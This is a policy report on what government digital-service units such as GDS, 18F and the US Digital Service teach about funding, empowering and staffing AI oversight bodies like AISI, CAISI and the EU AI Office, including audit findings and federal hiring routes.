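# What digital-service units teach about staffing government bodies that oversee AI

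## What are digital-service units, and which bodies oversee AI?

A digital-service unit is a small government team of engineers, designers and product managers that builds software, advises departments or helps them buy technology. The United Kingdom founded the best-known early example in 2011, and the United States founded three in 2014 and 2015. These units hired people whom civil services had seldom employed, many of them from technology companies. Governments recruited them using special hiring rules, short fixed terms and the backing of senior politicians.

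Since 2023 governments have faced a similar but narrower shortage of people who can test and regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most such people work for the companies that build those models. An AI oversight body is any government body that tests, sets standards for or regulates AI. These bodies include regulators with legal powers and AI safety institutes, which evaluate advanced models but usually cannot compel a company to do anything.

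### The failures that led to digital-service units

In Britain, the trouble came from a series of very large computing projects. The most expensive was the National Programme for IT, which began in 2002 and was meant to give every patient in England an electronic health record. By 2011 its expected cost had reached about £11.4 billion, many hospitals still lacked the promised systems, and ministers announced that they would break up the programme. That year a House of Commons committee published an inquiry into government computing with the phrase "a recipe for rip-offs" in its title. The committee blamed dependence on a handful of big suppliers and a lack of government staff who could challenge them.

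HealthCare.gov, the website where Americans buy insurance under the Affordable Care Act, opened in October 2013. Kayla Schwoerer writes in *How 18F Transformed Government Technology and Why Its Elimination Matters* that it failed under just 2,000 simultaneous users, while millions of people saw error messages and frozen screens. The government had divided the work among dozens of contracts, and no contractor was responsible for the whole system. A small group of engineers, several of them on leave from technology companies, repaired the site over the following weeks.

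The founders of the new units drew much the same lesson from both cases, that governments had contracted out so much technical work that they no longer employed enough people who could tell good work from bad.

### Four units and their jobs

The Government Digital Service (GDS) opened in 2011 in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. It followed a review in which the entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox recommended that one central team control how the public experiences government online. GDS built GOV.UK, a single website that replaced hundreds of separate ones, set standards for departments' online services and reviewed their spending on technology. It employed well over 500 people at its height in the 2010s. It now belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose spending plans for 2026–27 increase the GDS budget by £117.2 million.

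18F was an in-house consultancy in the General Services Administration, which handles buildings and purchasing for the rest of the federal government. It was named after the agency's address, 1800 F Street in Washington. According to Schwoerer, a group of Presidential Innovation Fellows, outsiders on short government placements, founded 18F on 19 March 2014, less than six months after the HealthCare.gov launch. Agencies came to it for help and paid for its time. Its teams built software with them, helped them choose and supervise contractors, or taught their staff to do both. In 2016, when it had about 200 staff, it also began serving state and local governments that receive federal money. The Trump administration closed it on 1 March 2025.

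President Obama's administration created the US Digital Service in August 2014 inside the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office. Some of its first members had helped repair HealthCare.gov, and the unit made such repairs its permanent job, sending small teams into agencies whose important services were failing or about to fail. At its largest it had a little over 200 people. In January 2025 President Trump turned it into the US DOGE Service.

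The Defense Digital Service was the smallest of the four, with fewer than a hundred people. Ash Carter, then Secretary of Defense, set it up in his own office in November 2015 to do similar work on military systems. The Pentagon moved it into its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022.

None of these units was large by the standards of its government. They dealt with companies constantly, as customers or as advisers to customers, but none of them existed mainly to police the private sector.

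### The bodies that oversee AI

The British body came first. In 2023 the government formed a taskforce on frontier AI, and that November turned it into the AI Safety Institute. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the abbreviation AISI. It is a directorate of DSIT, which is now also the parent department of GDS. AISI describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its staff test models, often before release, for capabilities that bear on national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. They also study safeguards and publish testing software, which researchers elsewhere use. AISI has no statutory power to make a company hand over a model or to delay a release.

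The AI Security Institute (AISI) is about the size that 18F and the US Digital Service reached at their peaks. *Director AISI*, a job advertisement the institute published in June 2026, gives a staff of about 200, more than 100 of them technical. The rest work on policy, operations, delivery and national security. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for AISI in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. The department describes those sums as enough to maintain current operations, but cautions that all its figures are a guide. A flat £60 million will buy less each year as prices rise, while DSIT's overall research budget is due to grow in real terms. The one-year increase for GDS is nearly twice AISI's entire annual allocation.

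The American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. CAISI below means the centre under any of these names.

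CAISI does more than testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, and assessments of foreign systems, including a search for hidden backdoors. CAISI also helps industry write voluntary standards and represents American interests against what the administration regards as burdensome foreign regulation. The same body therefore examines American AI companies, serves as their main point of contact in government and argues for them abroad. Like AISI, it cannot compel a company to take part. The centre had no permanent director in November 2026, and Garance Burke of the Associated Press calls it "tiny" in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

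The European Commission established the EU AI Office in early 2024 within its directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology. The Office enforces the part of the EU's AI Act that governs general-purpose models, while national authorities police most other uses of AI. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries systemic risk.

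The Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers. In 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, policy officials and technical specialists. Its initial funding was about €46.5 million.

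### How much money CAISI has

Burke reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The much larger figures that circulate for American government work on AI are mostly accurate, but they describe different things.

President Trump signed the appropriations law for fiscal year 2026 on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. In an accompanying explanatory statement, Congress told agencies how to divide their money. The statement, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, directs NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement science, and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wrote to Congress with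 some two dozen other organisations to ask for more, treats the $10 million as part of the $55 million. That is the natural reading, though the quoted wording is not conclusive.

NIST's budget office gives a slightly higher figure. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's budget at $11.0 million and reported that the administration had asked for $28.0 million for fiscal 2027.

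| Sum | What it pays for | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| $1.85 billion | All of NIST, including $663 million for local and other projects that members of Congress picked | Enacted for 2026 |
| $843.9 million | NIST's laboratory programmes | Enacted for 2026 |
| At least $55 million | AI research and measurement across NIST | Direction from Congress for 2026 |
| Up to $10 million | CAISI | Direction from Congress for 2026 |
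| $11.0 million | CAISI, by NIST's own count | Level in June 2026 |
| $28.0 million | CAISI | Administration's request for 2027 |

The one-eighth ratio of CAISI's budget to AISI's is about right. AISI's £60 million is worth $80 million at about $1.33 to the pound. NIST's figure of $11.0 million for CAISI would make the ratio closer to one-seventh, and the full $28.0 million requested would still give CAISI only about a third of what AISI has. The same request would increase CAISI's funding but cut the total for its parent NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

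CAISI can draw on experts its budget does not pay for. It leads a taskforce with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. But these experts work for other agencies, and after computing costs, CAISI's $10 million does not pay for many specialists of its own.

### Helping a department and judging a company

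Digital-service units and the bodies that oversee AI both have to bring scarce technical people into government, so the record of the older digital-service units is worth studying. The two kinds of institution differ in the work those people do once hired.

A digital-service unit usually works for a department that wants its help, though the department may be embarrassed or slow, and some of its officials may resent the newcomers. GDS could use its control over spending as well as persuasion. Still, the department and the unit belong to the same government, and both gain if the service works. The department can give the unit's engineers access to its systems, and the public soon finds out whether they have succeeded. For example, people without specialist knowledge could see that HealthCare.gov had failed.

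An AI oversight body judges a private company's product. The company may welcome a free expert examination, particularly one that draws on government knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, but it may also want to protect its launch date and trade secrets. It knows far more about the model than the examiner does, having built it, and employs many more people who understand such systems. Success is also harder to see. If evaluators miss a dangerous capability, nothing may happen for months, and if they find one and the company quietly fixes it, the public may never hear about it.

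Burke compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which American officials crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards. A car regulator can buy its test vehicles from a dealer, but the most advanced AI models exist only on their makers' computers before release, so an institute without legal powers sees them on terms that the makers accept. In its job advertisement, AISI asks its next director to work with leading developers by "securing cooperation while maintaining independence and public trust". Those aims can conflict, since a company that dislikes an institute's findings can give it less access.

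An institute needs no such permission to test open-weight models, because their developers publish the files that make them run. Anyone with enough computing power can test them, as CAISI did in 2026 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. But these models trail the best ones. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another recent open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed on cyber tasks about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that could test only open-weight models would therefore be studying dangers that had already reached the public in closed products.

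The EU AI Office can demand access to a model and can fine a provider that refuses, whereas AISI and CAISI have to ask. But it still needs staff who know which documents to demand, which tests to run and whether the company's answers make sense. It also needs evidence that will withstand a court challenge from a company with excellent lawyers. Unlike a testing institute, which can publish a tentative finding and revise it later, a regulator that orders a model off the market has to defend its decision, so it needs investigators and lawyers who can work with the engineers.

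## What did digital-service units achieve, and what gave them influence?

The digital-service units had a mixed record. They rescued failing websites, built services that most of their users liked and cut departments' spending on technology. Auditors also found large losses, ambitious products with few users and a habit of starting work without deciding how to measure it. Much of this record follows from how each unit got its influence, which affected the projects it took on and who opposed it.

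### Repairs, tax returns and savings

HealthCare.gov is the best-known repair. On 1 December 2013, two months after the failed launch, the US health department reported that the site could serve 50,000 users at once, up from fewer than 2,000, and that its error rate had fallen below 1%. Those are the department's own figures, but the public could see that the site now worked. The repair is weaker evidence of what the US Digital Service achieved, because the unit did not yet exist. The engineers brought in to help worked alongside the original contractors and had the president's full attention, so it is hard to say how much they achieved by themselves. The unit later continued the work, and the U.S. Digital Service's *2016 Report to Congress* (2016) lists HealthCare.gov first among its high-priority projects.

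Much fuller figures are available for Direct File, a free website where Americans could file a federal tax return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) without using a software company. The IRS built it with help from 18F and the US Digital Service, and ran it in 12 states in 2024 and 25 states in 2025. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, covered the 2024 pilot in *Inflation Reduction Act* (2025) and the second year in *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026). The table adds figures from the Treasury Department's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025) and from an internal IRS report described in Route Fifty's *Direct File is 'beloved by its users,' internal IRS report says* (2025).

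| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers potentially eligible | 19 million | 32 million |
| Taxpayers who signed in | 423,450 | 751,000 |
| Accepted returns | 140,803 | 296,531 |
| Share of submissions rejected | 27% | 12% |
| Surveyed users who rated it "excellent" or "above average" | 90% | 94% |
| Reported cost | $24.6 million, including development | $16.2 million (TIGTA) or at least $41 million (Treasury) |

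The product improved between the two years and its users liked it, though the IRS did not survey people who gave up partway. In 2025, 59% of those who signed in never submitted a return through the site, including some who had discovered they were not eligible.

The cost is less certain. The pilot cost about $175 per accepted return by the IRS's figures. TIGTA identified another $8.8 million that the IRS had left out, mostly the estimated pay and benefits of about 29 US Digital Service staff on loan. Including that money raises the cost to about $237 a return, though first-year costs include building the product. The Department of the Treasury calculated a cost of at least $138 a return for 2025. The $16.2 million that TIGTA recorded works out to about $55 a return, but it covers only payments between October 2024 and May 2025. Earlier preparation probably explains part of the difference.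 Both 2025 figures omit some support staff.

The Treasury suspended Direct File in October 2025, citing low use and relatively high cost. Merici Vinton, its former deputy head, replied in Nextgov/FCW's *IRS returns to relying on tax prep companies for free filing options* (2025) that it was "killed before hitting scale". Its managers had a reasonable excuse for the low use, because outreach was thin, news outlets reported in February 2025 that the service had already been abolished, and the team was ordered in mid-March to stop development. The Economic Security Project's *Direct File usage and cost levels*, written by supporters, projects that the service would have handled nearly 10 million returns a year by 2028, at $12 each, if the administration had backed it. That would have required more than thirtyfold growth in three years. Fewer than 1% of eligible taxpayers filed through the site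 in either year, while about 3% used Free File, the older scheme in which software companies provide the service at little cost to the IRS. Direct File shows that a small government team could build a working tax service, but it is still unclear whether the service would have become good value.

The largest financial claim comes from Britain, where GDS reported that its controls on departments' technology spending saved £1.3 billion in the five years to April 2016, according to the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017). That was more than four times GDS's budgets for those years, which totalled about £305 million. Government internal auditors gave the 2015–16 savings only "moderate" assurance, because GDS had calculated them from business cases for unfinished projects. The National Audit Office had also judged in 2013 that only 41% of the savings from spending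 controls were likely to recur every year. One-off savings still count towards the total, however, and even half the reported amount would be more than twice GDS's budgets.

### What the auditors criticised

The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending for Parliament, examined whether GDS had changed how departments worked as well as how their websites looked. Its staff interviewed officials, read business cases and analysed spending requests. They credited GDS with spreading new methods quickly and with showing through GOV.UK that common standards could work across government.

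The results were poorer where GDS tried to change whole services. In 2012 it chose 25 "exemplars", large public services that departments would redesign from end to end with its help. By March 2015, 15 were live and five more were on public trial. GDS's own review found that benefits exceeded costs in only 12 of the 22 exemplars with usable data. In nearly two-thirds, the improved website had not led the department to reorganise the older systems behind it or make them more efficient.

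GDS did worse still with Verify, a system that let people prove their identity once and then use many government services. In 2014 GDS expected more than 100 services to adopt it by 2016. In February 2017 the National Audit Office counted 12, nine of which also let people sign in another way. Verify had 1.1 million accounts, against a forecast of 4.4 million by the end of March. Computer Weekly's *GDS cut expected benefits of troubled Gov.uk Verify system by 75%* reports that GDS later cut its estimate of the benefits by 75%, and that auditors could not reproduce even the lower figure.

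The American equivalent, Login.gov, began at 18F and later became a separate programme in the same part of the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA's inspector general investigated it in 2022 after the agency's lawyers reported possible misconduct. The findings, published in 2023 and summarised in *GSA Misled Customers on Login.gov's Compliance with Digital Identity Standards*, were that GSA knew Login.gov did not meet a federal standard for checking identity and failed to tell the agencies that used it. NIST, now the parent of CAISI, had written the standard. The agencies had relied on GSA, the seller, to tell them whether its product complied, and independent testing of AI models is meant to avoid that kind of reliance.

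The American units mostly satisfied the agency managers they worked for. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 32 projects by 18F and 13 by the US Digital Service, and surveyed the agency managers responsible for them. GAO's *Digital Service Programs* (2016) reports that 23 of the 26 managers who answered about 18F were satisfied, as were all nine who answered about the US Digital Service. But many of these managers had asked for the help, and their satisfaction does not prove that services improved for the public.

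GAO's main complaint was that neither unit could show its overall results. The US Digital Service had set performance measures for only one of its goals. GAO recommended measurable outcomes with targets, and 18F eventually adopted them. The US Digital Service preferred to describe the problem, solution and effect of each project. This is a fair way to report on work as varied as visas and veterans' benefits, but it let the unit choose its measures of success after the fact. In May 2024 the Office of Management and Budget told GAO that it planned no further action on the recommendation.

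### GDS could refuse spending

The public administration scholar Amanda Clarke compared several of these units in *Digital Government Units* (2020) and found that they shared working methods but differed in their formal powers. GDS had the strongest powers of the units described here, because departments needed its approval to spend their own money.

The spending controls began in March 2011. Under the rules in force in 2017, a department had to apply to GDS before spending more than £5 million on technology or more than £100,000 on a digital service. It had to apply before spending any amount on public websites, mobile apps or online transactions. The department submitted its plans at key stages, and GDS staff checked them against published standards. The Minister for the Cabinet Office made the final decision on technology spending above £5 million. Any service with more than 100,000 transactions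 a year also had to go through three assessments before GDS accepted it on GOV.UK as a live service. Departments passed 66% of the 283 assessments that GDS completed between April 2014 and December 2016.

Spending controls gave GDS a say in projects whose owners would not have asked for its advice. They also left the unit with many small requests to review. A team of eight handled about 500 requests a year, and the National Audit Office found that requests below £1 million took up 47% of the time spent on controls but produced 1% of the savings.

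GDS had written its standards as broad principles. Officials told the auditors that they could not predict how it would apply them, and departments resented the uncertainty. Guidance on how government computer systems should exchange data was scattered across a manual, a code of practice and at least 11 blog posts. Departments also tended to apply late. In 2016–17, GDS had not previously seen 40% of the projects that reached it with a full business case, the stage at which changes are expensive.

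Large technology suppliers also had reason to dislike GDS, because it restricted contracts above £100 million and tried to shorten the rest. But they lost little business. Large companies still received 94% of government spending on digital and technology suppliers in 2015–16, down less than one percentage point from three years earlier.

A veto could stop a department from buying something but could not easily make it adopt an alternative. GDS meant Verify to be compulsory but had to soften the rule when departments found the system hard to use. One department kept an improved version of the older sign-in system that Verify was supposed to replace.

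### The US Digital Service had the White House behind it

The US Digital Service had no comparable veto, but an agency head who ignored it risked a call from the White House. Congress funded the service through a central technology budget, so it could choose projects without asking who would pay.

The US Digital Service looked for projects in the Office of Management and Budget's public tracker of technology projects, in Government Accountability Office reports and in conversations with agency leaders. It then applied three tests, in order of importance: how much good the work would do for the people in greatest need, whether the unit's effort would be cost-effective, and whether other agencies could reuse the result. These criteria led it to work on big, visible failures. In 2015, for example, it helped to stabilise the State Department's visa database during an outage that lasted several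 weeks.

The U.S. Digital Service usually went into agencies by invitation. In *Learning From the Legacy of 18F* (2025), David Eaves, an academic who studies digital government, and Hillary Hartley, a co-founder of 18F, compare it to the Marine Corps and write that it sometimes went in unasked when the need was great. Even then, it depended on its hosts. Mikey Dickerson, its first administrator, told a House hearing that his teams did best when they were small, had agency leaders' support and worked closely with the existing contractors (Nextgov, *House Oversight Probes Obama's Tech Teams*, 2016).

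Agencies' chief information officers were the people most likely to object, because the law makes them responsible for technology projects. Nextgov's *Digital Service Teams Sidestep CIOs, Lack Clear Performance Metrics* (2016) reports GAO auditors' concern that the unit was leaving these officers out of decisions. The unit was also encouraging agencies to set up their own digital teams, but only one of the four agencies GAO examined had settled how its new team would work with the chief information officer. *Digital Service Teams in Government* (2019), Ines Mergel's study of the American teams, treats their position outside the chief information officer's office as one of their defining features. This position let the teams work quickly, but it also meant that the officials who would maintain the repaired systems had not always agreed to the repairs. Some agencies later fixed this problem,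 including the Department of Veterans Affairs, which moved its digital team into the chief information officer's organisation in 2020.

### 18F lived on fees

18F had no veto and was not based in the White House. It worked only for agencies that invited it, and those agencies paid for the work. Eaves and Hartley compare it to the Peace Corps.

The arrangement is called cost recovery. GSA lent 18F money from the Acquisition Services Fund, a pool of about $1.3 billion that GSA fills by charging other agencies for goods and services. 18F used the loan to pay salaries. An agency that wanted help signed an agreement, and 18F billed it for the hours staff recorded on the project, at up to $205 an hour. Over time the fees had to cover all of 18F's costs, including holidays, training, management and the hours between projects.

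A simplified example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a unit employs 100 people for 2,000 paid hours each. Each paid hour costs $100 in salary and overheads, and customers pay $200 per hour of project work. The unit breaks even if its staff spend exactly half their paid hours on customer projects.

| | Breaking even | Slightly too little paid work | After hiring 50 more people |
|---|---|---|---|
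| Staff | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Paid hours | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Hours billed to customers | 100,000 (50%) | 96,000 (48%) | 96,000 (32%) |
| Revenue | $20.0 million | $19.2 million | $19.2 million |
| Cost | $20.0 million | $20.0 million | $30.0 million |
| Result | $0 | Loss of $0.8 million | Loss of $10.8 million |

A shortfall of two percentage points costs $800,000 a year, which the unit could recover by charging about $208 an hour. Hiring ahead of demand is far riskier, because the unit starts paying each new salary immediately and the new work may not come.

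18F lost $31.66 million between its launch and June 2016. GSA's inspector general examined its finances, its billing and 202 of its agreements after senior GSA officials complained about its management. *Evaluation of 18F* (GSA OIG, 2016) found that 18F needed to bill between 50% and 53% of staff time but billed 48%. Its staff grew from 33 people in April 2014 to 201 in March 2016. It forecast revenue of $84.2 million for fiscal 2016, but in the first nine months it earned $27.8 million and spent $41.3 million. Fees therefore covered about two-thirds of its costs, and the shortfall in billed hours was too small to explain the gap. 18F had also set its prices partly to avoid discouraging customers.

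Managers at 18F and GSA defended the unit's hiring and losses. 18F's executive director said he kept hiring because the unit did not have enough staff to accept every request. GSA's leaders pointed out that other programmes paid for by the same fund also lost money in their early years. One regional administrator suggested asking the head of GSA whether she minded losing more than $2.5 million to bring 100 more great people into government. That was a serious question for a government short of engineers, but 18F had agreed to repay the money, and GSA OIG found that the unit had no workable plan to do so.

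The two sides also disagreed about the unbilled hours. The inspector general listed nearly 14,000 hours on publicity and 727 on branding, including a new logo. Eaves and Hartley argue that the loan gave 18F time to notice problems that many agencies shared and to build common tools for them, such as Cloud.gov, a ready-made hosting service that met federal security rules. They credit another early tool, which let officials compare contract prices, with saving hundreds of millions of dollars, though they give no calculation and Hartley helped found the unit. Both accounts can be true, because under cost recovery, time spent on a logo and time spent on a shared hosting service both count as unbilled.

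Fees also influenced which agencies got help. 18F could work only for agencies that wanted to change and could pay, and Eaves and Hartley concede that the constant need to sell "sometimes prevented it from addressing the most critical needs". GSA itself was one of the two biggest customers, accounting for more than a third of the billed hours, so the fees were a weaker test of outside demand than they seemed.

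Contractors lobbied against 18F, a government team that might replace them, and the unit also had opponents inside its own agency, GSA. GSA's lawyers warned 18F at least 22 times in two years not to start work without a signed agreement, and its finance office did so at least 13 times, but the practice continued. The official responsible for the fund repeatedly advised a pause in hiring. Federal News Network described the unit's response to such advice as smug. GSA OIG (2017) then reported that 18F had routinely ignored the agency's computer security rules. GSA itself investigated and found nothing improper in using the fund, but it accused the leaders of 18F's parent service of "gross mismanagement".

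According to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office*, 18F regained some of its customers' trust in its last few years and had completed 455 projects for 34 agencies and other federal bodies by its tenth anniversary in 2024.

### Testing AI by invitation

AISI and CAISI depend on invitations, as 18F did, but their governments pay for them, and that arrangement is worth keeping. By mid-2016, 18F had worked for 31 agencies and could withstand losing one. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. If an institute relied on their fees, offending a single developer could cost it a large part of its payroll, and its managers would know this when deciding how bluntly to write a finding.

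Even a publicly funded unit has little control over whom it works with if it depends on invitations. 18F worked with agencies that were ready to change, which were not always those with the worst systems. Similarly, an AI safety institute will tend to see models from developers that expect to do well or that want its classified expertise. A developer with something to hide can decline, or offer access too late for a thorough test. Reassuring results are therefore weak evidence about the models the institute never saw. It would help if institutes published which developers refused and how much time and access the others allowed, though some companies might then withdraw.

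Repeat invitations are a poor measure of a testing institute's success. A developer may come back because the tests found real dangers, or because they caused it no trouble. GAO advised the US Digital Service to choose in advance which outcomes to measure, and the same advice applies to an institute. It could count the serious weaknesses it found that the developer had missed, and how many of those the developer fixed before release.

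The EU AI Office can order a model off the market, a power closer to GDS's veto. Minor cases could take up much of its staff's time, as they did for GDS's eight reviewers, and companies will complain, as British departments did, if they cannot tell in advance what will pass. The British and American governments could give AISI and CAISI part of this power by refusing to buy any model that their own institute has not tested. Developers that want public contracts would then have a reason to invite the institutes to test their models.

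## How did digital-service units hire specialists quickly?

The US Digital Service and 18F wanted engineers who could get a job offer from a company within weeks, but civil service hiring usually takes months. Both units used exceptions to the ordinary hiring rules. They also employed their own recruiters and had engineers judge applicants instead of human-resources staff, which the ordinary rules already allowed. A government that copies only the exceptions may therefore gain less speed than it expects.

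### An ordinary federal hire

Most US federal civilian employees work in the competitive service, where agencies announce jobs openly, then rate and rank the applicants. Congress began this system in 1883 to stop politicians from handing out government jobs to their supporters. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central human-resources agency, writes the detailed rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) sets them out step by step.

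An agency that wants a software engineer begins with a job analysis, a list of the job's tasks and the skills they require. It then posts an announcement on USAJOBS, the government's jobs website. Some good candidates never notice the announcement. Rebuilding.tech's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent* gives the example of a technical AI policy job that an agency advertises as "IT Specialist".

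Until 2025, most agencies asked applicants to rate their own skills, often on a scale from one to five. Human-resources staff compared each résumé with the job announcement and used the self-ratings to score applicants. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024), 90% of competitive announcements open to the public relied on those two checks alone. The reviewers seldom knew enough about software to spot inflated claims, so applicants who gave themselves top marks for everything and repeated the announcement's wording could outscore a better engineer who answered candidly and sent the short résumé that companies expect.

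The agency next ranks the people it considers qualified. From 2010 it sorted them into groups such as "best qualified" and "well qualified". Veterans' preference, a legal advantage for many former members of the armed forces and some of their relatives, puts eligible applicants ahead of others in the same group. A manager normally cannot pass over a veteran for a non-veteran in that group.

Human-resources staff send the hiring manager a list of the top names, called a certificate. The manager interviews some of the candidates and makes an offer, or returns the certificate unused and starts again. According to Rebuilding.tech, only 51% of USAJOBS postings lead to a hire. In GovLoop's *New Hiring Pilot Could Help Agencies Find Qualified Candidates Faster*, Margaret Weichert, a senior official in the first Trump administration, blamed the weak screening: "People who are not qualified are essentially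 blocking people who are qualified."

A candidate who accepts an offer still has to pass a background check and, for some jobs, obtain a security clearance. The average federal hire took 101 days in fiscal 2024, according to OPM data reported by MeriTalk. The Federation of American Scientists divides that into 55 days from the manager's request to the accepted offer and 46 more before the person starts work. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, puts the current average at 87 days in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. OPM's target is 80 days. Technical jobs often take six to nine months, according to Rebuilding.tech, and an engineer with another offer is unlikely to wait that long.

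### Legal routes around the process

Some federal jobs belong to the excepted service, which is exempt from the standard hiring rules. OPM lists these jobs in several schedules, of which Schedule A covers work for which the usual examination is impractical. Schedule A has long included lawyers and chaplains. The digital-service units found its provision for fellowships and similar programmes, known as Schedule A(r), very useful. That provision was still in *Part 213—Excepted Service* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules, in July 2026.

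Schedule A(r) lets an agency appoint people from "limited applicant pools" for up to four years, for purposes that include bringing in experienced practitioners from industry. The agency writes its own qualification standards and needs no further approval from OPM. It can advertise on its own website instead of USAJOBS, though it must still apply veterans' preference. 18F used Schedule A to hire most of its staff on two-year terms, renewable for two more (Peña and Stokes, *Tour of Duty Hiring in the Federal Government*, 2019).

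In May 2015, OPM created another Schedule A authority specifically for digital teams. *Smarter IT Delivery Schedule A Hiring Authority* (Archuleta, 2015) let agencies fill technical posts for up to a year at a time, but required every appointment to end by 30 September 2017. The Office of Management and Budget, home of the US Digital Service, had its own authority to hire up to 34 digital specialists. That authority was still in force in June 2022, according to OPM's *Excepted Service; Consolidated Listing of Schedules A, B, and C Exceptions*.

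Direct-hire authority lets an agency fill a competitive-service job without rating and ranking candidates or applying veterans' preference. The agency must still advertise the job on USAJOBS and show that candidates are scarce or the need is critical. OPM has authorised direct hire for technical AI jobs through 2028 (Mahmood, 2026, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*).

The table compares Schedule A(r) and direct hire with four other routes. It draws on Peña and Stokes, Mahmood, the federal rules, and *Hiring Authorities*, a guide from Technology Transformation Services (TTS), the office that contained 18F.

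| Route | Legal basis | Longest stay | Job protection | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule A(r), fellowships and exchanges | 5 CFR 213.3102(r) | Four years | Weak; no right to another federal job afterwards | Engineers on two-year terms at 18F; entrepreneurs at the health department |
| Schedule A, critical need | 5 CFR 213.3102(i)(2) | 30 days, plus 30 more | Very weak | Starting someone while the agency completes a longer appointment |
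| Direct hire | 5 USC 3304; 5 CFR 337, subpart B | No limit for permanent jobs; limits on terms vary | Ordinary protection for permanent staff after probation | Information technology, cybersecurity and AI jobs |
| Term appointment | 5 CFR 316, subpart C | Usually four years | Some during the term, none after it ends | Projects with an expected end date |
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | 5 USC 3371–3375 | Four years | Depends mainly on the home employer | Researchers from universities, nonprofits and state governments |
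| Special government employee | 18 USC 202 | 130 days in a year | Very weak | Part-time experts who keep their outside jobs |

Agencies can combine some of these, as GSA did when it used direct hire to fill term jobs in information technology that could last up to eight years. But a term appointment does not by itself exempt an agency from open competition. Special government employee is a status under ethics law, so an agency still needs a separate authority to appoint the person, often the one for experts and consultants.

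Each route also restricts whom an agency can hire or what the person can do. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act does not cover loans from private companies, which employ most frontier AI specialists. Peña and Stokes add that the law may bar consultants and fellows from supervising staff. A unit staffed only by consultants and fellows would need permanent officials to manage them.

Excepted appointments usually give people less security too. The IRS's *Employment in the Excepted Service* prescribes a two-year trial period unless another rule sets a shorter one, so an engineer on a two-year term may spend all of it on trial. An agency also cannot convert a Schedule A(r) fellow to a permanent job when the appointment ends, according to the Truman Foundation's *Hiring Authority*. The fellow would have to compete for one like any outside applicant. By contrast, someone hired permanently through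 direct hire gains competitive status and can apply for many internal vacancies.

### Specialists as screeners

In late 2018 OPM invited the US Digital Service (USDS) to study why competitive hiring often failed. GovLoop's *USDS, OPM Test New Ideas for Improving Hiring Outcomes* reports that USDS recommended replacing applicants' self-ratings with assessments by people who knew the work. The two agencies called this a subject matter expert qualification assessment and tested it under existing law.

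The first pilots took place in spring 2019 at the Department of Health and Human Services and at the National Park Service, part of the Department of the Interior. Both wanted experienced information-technology specialists and had received certificates listing no suitable candidates, although they knew qualified people had applied.

The U.S. Digital Service's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot* (2019) describes the procedure. Eight specialists at each agency held a workshop with human-resources staff to decide what a new employee would need to know and to begin writing interview questions. The specialists then read only the first two or three pages of each résumé, which removed the advantage of the very long résumés common in government. Applicants who passed this review had a telephone interview with one specialist, and those who passed the first interview had a second. Human-resources staff applied veterans'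 preference and ranked the candidates only after these assessments.

| | Health and Human Services | Interior |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Up to 10 | Up to 7 |
| Applicants | 164 | 224 |
| Passed résumé review | 103 | 78 |
| Passed first interview | 54 | 38 |
| Found qualified | 36 (22%) | 25 (11%) |
| Hired | 7 | 13 |
| Found qualified in earlier ordinary rounds | 51% | 95% |
| Selected in earlier ordinary rounds | 3 on average | 0 |

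The change was greatest at the Interior Department. In its previous comparable hiring round, human-resources staff had declared 73 people qualified and the manager had chosen none of them. In the new round, the specialists approved 25 people and the department hired 13, nearly twice as many as it had planned.

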